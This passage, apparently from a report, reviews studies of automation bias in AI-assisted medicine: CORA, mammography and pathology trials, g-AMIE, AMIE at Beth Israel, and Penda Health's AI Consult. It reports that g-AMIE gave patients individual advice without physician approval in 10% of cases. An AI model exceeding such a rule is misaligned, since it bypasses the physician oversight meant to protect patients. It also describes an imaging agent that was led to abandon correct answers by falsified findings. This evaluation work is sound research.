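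Resistance differs from the share of AI errors that a reviewer catches because resistance leaves out cases in which the expert would have made a mistake anyway. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician ended up right in 31 of them, so physicians caught only 34% of its errors. Physicians also ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. In 61 of these, they had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's. In the other six, they had agreed with CORA and then switched to a wrong answer, perhaps because a citation confused them.

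Some of the gain in accuracy may come simply from the physicians reconsidering their answers, because no group did so without CORA. The physicians also could not look anything up, which they might do in a clinic.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues then split the same decisions by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

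| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations, because on the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the three saw a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But 15 of 23 physicians gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The physicians did not reliably notice when a cited passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to answer the question.

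The drop from 92% to 34.8% comes from only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure is 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician already inclined to switch may have rated them generously. Some questions may also have been confusing, which would make both the rating and the final answer worse. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

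Explanations may carry a similar risk. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

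### Errors planted on purpose

CORA was wrong in only one decision in eight, so the physicians had few chances to overrule its errors. Researchers can create more chances by planting errors. In the best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

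| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers are a poor estimate of what happens in a working clinic, though they are often cited in arguments about automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions at the start served to build trust. The numbers also compare only right and wrong suggestions. They don't show how many radiologists would have rated the 12 images correctly with no suggestion, so they can't be used to calculate how many resisted a wrong one.

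*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a later trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult unaltered advice from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

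The errors probably did more damage in the affected cases than these averages suggest. If they did no harm in the three cases that contained no errors, the loss in the other three was about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians chose to consult the LLM, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger still. The trial shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice and that 20 hours of training did not prevent this. It does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because it had no group without AI.

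### Why the rates differ

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reported an automation bias rate of 7%, which seems mild compared with these results. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. The 7% rate comes from 38 of the 560 aided estimates, in which an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies that found rates between 6% and 11%.

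The 7% is a share of *all* aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Resistance covers only the cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from which cases are counted.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PulmoFoundation, an AI that reads images of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each read 658 cases with and without its help, at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The AI was wrong in only 120 of the readings. The pathologist's final answer matched the AI's error in 93 of these, but the same pathologist had been right without the AI in only 12 of the 93.

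| Experiment | Share of answers where the AI was wrong | Right answers lost to wrong advice, as a share of all decisions | As a share of right answers that met wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | 12.5% | 17 of 736 (2.3%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Tumour-cell estimates | About half the estimates were not highly accurate | 38 of 560 (6.8%) | Not reported |
| Lung pathology | 2.3% | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | At least 12 of 39 (31%) |

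The last figure is a minimum because it assumes that the pathologists had been right on their own in all 27 readings where the AI's error did not carry over, and the true number may be lower. CORA's physicians were about ten times as prone to automation bias as the lung pathologists by the measure in the middle column, but the two groups could be much the same by the measure in the last column, since the lung AI gave the pathologists far fewer chances to go wrong.

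The lung study also shows that reviewers can miss an AI's errors without being biased. The pathologists caught at most 27 of the AI's 120 errors. In 81 of the 93 cases they missed, they had also been wrong without the AI. These cases were probably hard for everyone. More scepticism would not have helped much, but another test or a specialist might have.

The type of task matters too, because an expert estimating a percentage can adjust it by small amounts. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own earlier one (0.44 against 0.55). Near the 25% line, a small change is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The 7% also includes cases in which experts would have crossed the line after two weeks even without AI, because such estimates vary.

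Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 wrong switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The weight on the AI's figure was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. However, a countdown is an artificial source of pressure, and 19 cases per condition are too few to rule out a difference in how often wrong switches occur.

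Whether the AI misses a cancer or raises a false alarm may matter more for critical conclusions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 study in which ten readers judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also rested slightly less often on these images. When the AI had marked a healthy breast, the readers did better than they had alone, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. Readers can inspect and reject a false alarm, but a miss gives them nothing to inspect and may even suggest that there is nothing to find.

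Experience helps in some experiments. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on false alarms in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an older mammography study in which skill did not protect readers. Computer prompts raised sensitivity by 0.016 for the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue and lowered it by 0.145 for the six who were best. An organisation that relies on its most senior staff to catch the AI's errors should therefore test them as well.

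### Who should answer first

The physicians in the CORA study committed to an answer just before they saw the AI's, while the radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment saw the AI's suggestion from the start. This may partly explain why the radiologists did so badly, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's analysis before or after writing their own. The trial gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group first wrote their own, using ordinary reference sources, and then pasted it into the AI together with the case. In both groups, the AI also compared its analysis with the doctor's and criticised each diagnosis.

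The doctors scored 75% before any help, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with the AI first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the test that would affect a patient most, a statistically significant difference.

This result is weaker support for showing the AI's answer first than it seems, because the AI in this trial was usually right. When advice is mostly right, anything that makes doctors defer more will raise their average score. The trial is good evidence about whether doctors accept correct advice, but it provides little evidence about whether they reject wrong advice, which is mainly what a reviewer of critical conclusions is there to do.

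Asking the doctor first creates a different problem because the AI can copy the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48% when the prompt already included the doctor's answers, even with instructions to disregard them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 study of 21 models, found that misleading clinician input made every model less likely to list the correct diagnosis among its top three, while expert input made every model more likely to do so.

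Roy and colleagues found the same weakness in a small test of AI agents reading medical images. After the strongest of four agents had answered correctly, the researchers gave it a false finding. The agent abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding appeared as a radiologist's statement, and in 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The two versions also differed in format, so the attribution to a radiologist may not fully explain the difference. Still, an organisation that uses an LLM to check its experts should not show it their conclusions first.

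The safest order is probably for the doctor and the AI to answer separately and then compare their answers. The organisation can also use the doctor's recorded first answer to calculate adoption and resistance. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds versus 631), but this difference could be due to chance.

Another arrangement makes the AI one of two readers. Many breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI as when it was a human. Even so, final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers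 had set.

### Showing experts how confident the AI is

A confidence score can be shown to the reviewer as well as used to decide which cases to escalate. In a press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each AI output to reduce automation bias. This is reasonable because a reviewer who knows an answer is doubtful can spend more time on it. Whether it works depends on how the reviewer reacts to high scores, because some wrong answers will also get them.

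The most direct test is a mammography study by Kim, Bahl and others, presented at the society's conference in December 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a display with three zones: one for cases where a positive AI result is reliable, one for cases where a negative result is reliable, and one for cases where radiologists are advised to rely on their own judgement.

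| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with the three zones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| Share of negative readings that were correct | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

This is an impressive gain, and the approach is close to a gate because it returns uncertain cases to the radiologist. But specificity and ROC-AUC did not differ significantly. A rise in sensitivity without a clear rise in ROC-AUC can mean that readers became more willing to call an image suspicious without getting better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Hall does not mention random assignment or the number of readers, and Bahl herself calls for larger studies.

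The commercial tool in the eye-tracking study also displayed numbers, marking any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. On one healthy mammogram, six of ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. With the AI, which marked two areas at 35 and one at 10, only two readers marked anything. The low scores may have reassured readers, correctly in this case. But areas that scored below 10 had no mark or number, so the display gave no warning about cancers the AI missed, which are the errors readers are worst at catching.

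AI advice can also raise an expert's confidence without improving the answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's level of suspicion. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. In the tumour-cell experiment, the experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the AI, and they relied on the AI more when they felt more confident. A reviewer's confidence after seeing the AI's answer is therefore a weak independent check, and an organisation that wants to use reviewers' confidence should ask for it before showing them that answer.

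### g-AMIE: a physician approves every case

In all the experiments described so far, the expert decided how much to use the AI. g-AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients, cannot give a patient individual advice until a physician has edited and approved it. Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with human clinicians who worked under the same rule.

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician in the first years of practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Half of the scenarios involved conditions that a physician assistant should be able to handle alone, and the other half conditions that usually need a doctor.

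The conversation with g-AMIE has three phases:

1. It asks about symptoms and medical history until it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks questions that help to distinguish between those diagnoses.
3. It summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections and answers remaining questions.

The program that checks g-AMIE's messages can rewrite each one up to three times. The actors were instructed to ask about their diagnosis, which tested the rule against individual advice. g-AMIE withheld advice throughout the conversation in 90.0% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the physicians. In the remaining 10% of its cases, g-AMIE gave advice that no physician had approved.

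The human or AI that held the conversation then wrote a note and a draft message to the patient. An experienced physician reviewed both without knowing which had written them. Other physicians judged the results.

| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld advice throughout | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
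| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

g-AMIE was clearly better at this task, but the comparison is hard on the clinicians. They do not normally interview patients by text while refusing to discuss a diagnosis, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. Software also graded the accuracy of the diagnoses.

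Reviewers' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in four of the 60 g-AMIE cases, left it the same in 43 and made it worse in 13. Edits to the human clinicians' notes improved it more often, in 12 of the physicians' cases and ten of the other clinicians'. Reviewers have less to correct when the draft is better, but their edits can still do as much harm.

Besides checking the diagnosis, the physicians edited the notes, often adding advice to escalate a case to more urgent care. In one of g-AMIE's notes, the plan did not mention that the patient might need to go to hospital. But the physicians also shortened the notes, sometimes by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis, which are useful to anyone who checks the case later. The independent judges rated the reviewers' decisions as good in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and usually complained that the notes were poorly edited.

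Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That would help a clinic, but a gate could save much more time, since a physician still reads every case here. The trial also does not show how many dangerous errors the reviewers would have caught, because nobody planted any in g-AMIE's notes. Trials with real patients, such as AMIE's in Boston and the one with alerts in Kenya, have higher stakes but even less control over the errors.

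### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

The g-AMIE results give reason to ask whether experts should review a system that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which some of 50 physicians, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

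Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial, and their specially instructed AI did help doctors. They credit its collaborative design, which may be right, but their participants were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, against 32% in the earlier trial. The AI alone still had the highest average score, 87%, though not significantly higher than the two groups of doctors who used it. The trial took place in the winter of 2024–25, and current models would probably have a larger lead.

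In the CORA study, accepting every CORA answer would have been 87.5% accurate, five percentage points better than the physicians did with its help. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but introduced 67 of their own. Even when the physicians saw no supporting citation, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in which one side was right. In the lung pathology trial, the AI alone was right in about 98% of readings, compared with 91.7% for pathologists using it. If reviewers correct 34% of errors and turn 10% of correct answers into wrong ones, as in the CORA study, then under the formula that accounts for these new errors, review is justified only when the AI's chance of being correct is below about 76%, even if the review costs nothing.

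Specialists may also gain little from the AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a list of possible diagnoses from an LLM helped less experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased LLM answers removed much of the benefit.

These results are a strong argument against having a person re-decide every case by default, but a weaker one for removing the person, because accuracy counts every error equally. If the 31 errors that the physicians removed from CORA's answers were on average more than 2.2 times as harmful as the 67 they added, review reduced the total harm despite lowering accuracy. Chanda and colleagues did not measure harm, so nobody knows whether it did.

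Everett and colleagues report that with the AI as a second opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, almost always by a single point. Very low scores became less common, which matters more for safety than the average does. But one doctor noticed that the AI's analysis mentioned a fever when the patient's temperature was 99.6 °F, slightly below the usual threshold. A small error like this has little effect on an average score but could lead to the wrong treatment if nobody read the analysis critically.

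Like small random audits, experiments of this size may include none of the rare, dangerous errors. Researchers can plant some, but the planted errors in the trials above affected 30% or 50% of cases, and reviewers who see errors that often may stay more alert than reviewers who almost never see one. A more realistic test would plant a dangerous error in about one case in a hundred. Researchers would then need 10,000 reviewed cases to include roughly 100 planted errors, enough to estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about ten percentage points.

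## Trials with real patients

Researchers can't plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients, so they have to wait for errors to happen. Because serious errors are rare, even a large trial may not show whether a tool is safe or whether it helps. Two tools have been studied with real patients in this way: AMIE in Boston, where a physician watched the AI, and AI Consult in Nairobi, where the AI checked the clinician's work.

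### AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess

Brodeur and colleagues published their study of AMIE in March 2026. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. AMIE asked about the problem, summarised the answers so the patient could correct them, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Patients saw this list before any physician had approved it, which g-AMIE's rules forbid. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

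One of seven physicians supervised each chat, watching the patient's shared screen over a video call. The supervisor had to stop the chat if anyone was in danger, the AI caused distress, there was potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop.

After the chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers also paused recruiting after a pilot with ten patients, reviewed all the data, then continued under the same protocol.

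No supervisor stopped a chat, but on three occasions a supervisor added or corrected something. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced in October that the study had passed peer review.

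The first two remarks matter more than the third, because supervisors are there to catch critical problems such as a missed emergency. Neither counted as a stop, but a stricter physician might have decided that leaving a possible emergency unexplored had "potential for clinical harm". The count of zero stops therefore depends partly on how strictly the supervisors applied that criterion.

Two patients never had their appointment, so the diagnostic results cover 98. Three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart after eight weeks. AMIE's list of up to seven candidates included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 patients (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three for 73 patients and in first place for 55 (56%). The list is a good starting point for a doctor, but AMIE's first choice alone would have been wrong for 43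 of the 98 patients.

The charts are not a fully independent standard. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this group. Many of the doctors had read AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so part of the agreement may be due to AMIE's influence. In 57% of surveys from doctors who had read the transcript, the doctor reported that it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

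Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. The doctors had the advantage of a physical examination, the patient's records and AMIE's transcript.

AMIE's hidden reasoning included a probability for each diagnosis. These probabilities rose during the chat but showed no link with whether AMIE was right, so a safeguard that relied on them would not have worked. A weak link could still exist, because the sample of 98 patients was small and another LLM extracted the probabilities. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, the doctor had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Research staff had to email these files, which took time. A better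 connection to the clinic's records should help, but an organisation that relies on a doctor to review the AI's output still needs to check that the doctor has opened it.

### What no stops in 100 chats can show

Suppose that a proportion *p* of all chats would need stopping. The chance of seeing no stops in *n* chats is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the true rate were 3%, the chance of a clean record in 100 chats would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Higher rates would make a clean record even less likely. The result therefore rules out rates above about 3% at the usual 95% level, but it is consistent with any lower rate. For *n* chats, the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

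The clinic had 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study. If all of those patients had used AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant about 43 stops. Halfway through, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the chats had become slow. Each model therefore handled only about 50 chats, which raises the upper bound on the rate of stops for either model alone to about 6%. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 chats without a stop, each watched by a physician from start to finish.

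The bound applies only to chats that supervisors stopped, and dangerous chats may be more common. Nobody measured what share of the dangerous chats supervisors noticed, but if they noticed only half, the rate of dangerous chats could be as high as about 6%.

It also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Two people who wanted to discuss an excluded problem still started a chat, because their charts did not give the real reason for their visit. A clinic that relies on booking notes to keep certain patients away from an AI should expect some of them to reach it anyway.

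No participant needed a referral to emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise someone who did. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is probably the largest in the study's safety evidence. They also point out that patients knew a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from mentioning things they had read online that can mislead an LLM.

The study also had no comparison group. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it therefore supports no numerical claim about how much AMIE helps. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google and the telehealth company Included Health would compare Google's AI with standard practice in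 a randomised study of patients from across the United States, subject to ethics approval. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026), published in July, mentions this announcement but gives no results.

### AI Consult: the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health uses AI to catch clinicians' errors, and the clinician being checked decides whether the AI's warning is right. Most of Penda's staff are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship.

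Clinicians had to request feedback from the first version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

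OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis but did not mention the anaemia shown by the patient's blood test. AI Consult flagged the omission and recommended looking for the cause, perhaps with iron tests. The clinician then added iron-deficiency anaemia to the record, which seems a clear improvement. But the final record contains no iron test, so the clinician followed only part of the advice.

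Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but don't have to change anything, so an acknowledgement shows only that the alert was on the screen. If they do change the record, the check runs again and the colour may drop to yellow or green. To find out whether clinicians acted on red alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check was still red in at least one category.

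### Setting the alert levels

There is no numerical threshold between the colours. Penda set the levels by describing each one in the model's instructions and adding examples, then adjusted the wording as clinicians tried the tool. Korom and colleagues describe several of these changes, and most of them aimed to prevent alert fatigue:

- Missing vital signs stayed red, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them.
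- Gaps in the patient's history had also been causing red alerts. The missing questions were reasonable ones, but asking them all would have changed clinicians' work too much, so Penda made this rule more lenient.
- Penda stopped the tool from asking for tests its clinics do not offer. According to OpenAI, it also had to deal with alerts about missing blood pressure in children, which Penda does not routinely measure.
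- At one point, acknowledging a red alert itself triggered a new check of half-finished notes, which produced another red alert. The engineers removed that trigger.

Timing mattered as much as the levels. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Running the check after the clinician completed each field solved this, as long as the answer came quickly. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so engineers rewrote parts of the software to bring the average response time under three seconds. The green tick was also useful, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming.

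The physicians who later rated Penda's records found more errors in visits that ended in red than in those that ended in green. Each colour in the table comes from the tool's last check of the diagnosis or the treatment.

| Final colour | What the clinician has to do | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Nothing | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | Nothing, but a bell offers advice | 35.3% | 54.0% |
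| Red | View and acknowledge the alert | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours rank visits by risk for diagnosis and treatment, but they had no clear relation to errors in the choice of tests. One green diagnosis in five contained an error by the raters' standard, so green is a poor reason to skip other checks. If Penda sent only red cases to a senior doctor, that doctor would never see most of the other cases.

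Some yellow alerts are also important, though Penda's rules let clinicians leave them unopened. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

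### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda switched on AI Consult for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran in *shadow mode*, producing and storing alerts without displaying them. This let Penda compare how many problems each group left uncorrected. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and OpenAI paid for it.

The reported total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups in the study's own table (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without) add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group they came from. In the main period, from March, records from clinicians with AI Consult had fewer errors of every kind:

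| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

This is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits, and one fewer treatment error in every 14. It implies that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 57% to 49%. Those rates are high partly because the panel's standard was demanding. Agreement within the panel was also low. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic error was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

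A more serious weakness is that the raters saw only the written record. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end the notes of those using it were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now wrote down the answer would seem to have improved. Some of the reduction, especially in history-taking, is probably due to better note-keeping.

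Installing the tool was not enough to change what clinicians did. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so many clinicians who could see the alerts were not acting on them. Penda then began coaching, appointed enthusiastic users to help their colleagues, and gave each clinician their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed around 40%. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors had been small enough to be due to chance. Penda was also making the software faster and the alerts more reliable around this time, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the coaching.

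Ranking clinicians by how many red alerts they clear could encourage automation bias, because it rewards them for clearing an alert whether or not the AI is right. The published left-in-red figures do not distinguish between a clinician who fixed a problem and one who reworded the notes until the colour changed.

The share of visits in which the first check of any category was red also fell, from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Since these alerts came before the clinician had seen any advice on that part of the visit, Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. That is plausible, though the clinicians may also have been learning to write notes in a way that avoids red alerts.

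Only about 39% of patients answered Penda's follow-up call. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better eight days after the visit, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Penda's staff also filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them in the AI group. The tool's advice did not cause harm in any of these cases. Two of the patients died, and AI Consult had produced red alerts for both. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without access to the alerts. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen whose clinician did have the tool. The alerts recommended checking the infant's breathing and giving oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. This happened early on, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda did not yet record acknowledgements. Two cases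 are too few to show how often alerts could save lives, but the second shows that a correct, critical alert can fail to reach the clinician or change the patient's care, and that without a log no one can tell which happened.

### The 2026 randomised trial

Another team, including three researchers from the 2025 study, tested a nearly identical tool with patients' health as the main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial.

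The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days. It covered return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harmful events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or a death. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in telephoned on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from an independent panel judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval ranges from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients.

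The AI group had slightly more failures but came out ahead after adjustment, probably because the two groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. If patients at some clinics are sicker or more likely to return, the group with more patients there will have more failures regardless of the tool's effect.

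An uneven split of patients between clinics can reverse a trial's result. In an invented example with two clinics, AI Consult cuts failures by a quarter in each, but most of the AI group's patients attend the clinic where failures are common. The AI group can therefore have a higher overall failure rate than the group without AI.

| | Control group | AI group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with many failures | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
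| Clinic with few failures | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The adjusted analysis largely compares patients within the same clinic, which is the fairer comparison. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI group, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the count suggests. The adjustment was part of the main analysis, so the researchers did not add it to rescue a disappointing result. But the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it justifies little more than a bigger trial.

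The trial is more reassuring about harm, within limits. There were 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital stays and six deaths), and reviewers attributed none to AI Consult. By the same 3/*n* approximation, finding no such harm among 4,693 patients rules out a rate above about 0.06%, assuming the reviewers would have recognised it. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so even that rate would mean roughly 250 patients seriously harmed a year. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the lack of a difference as proof that the tool is equally safe.

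### A thousand red alerts

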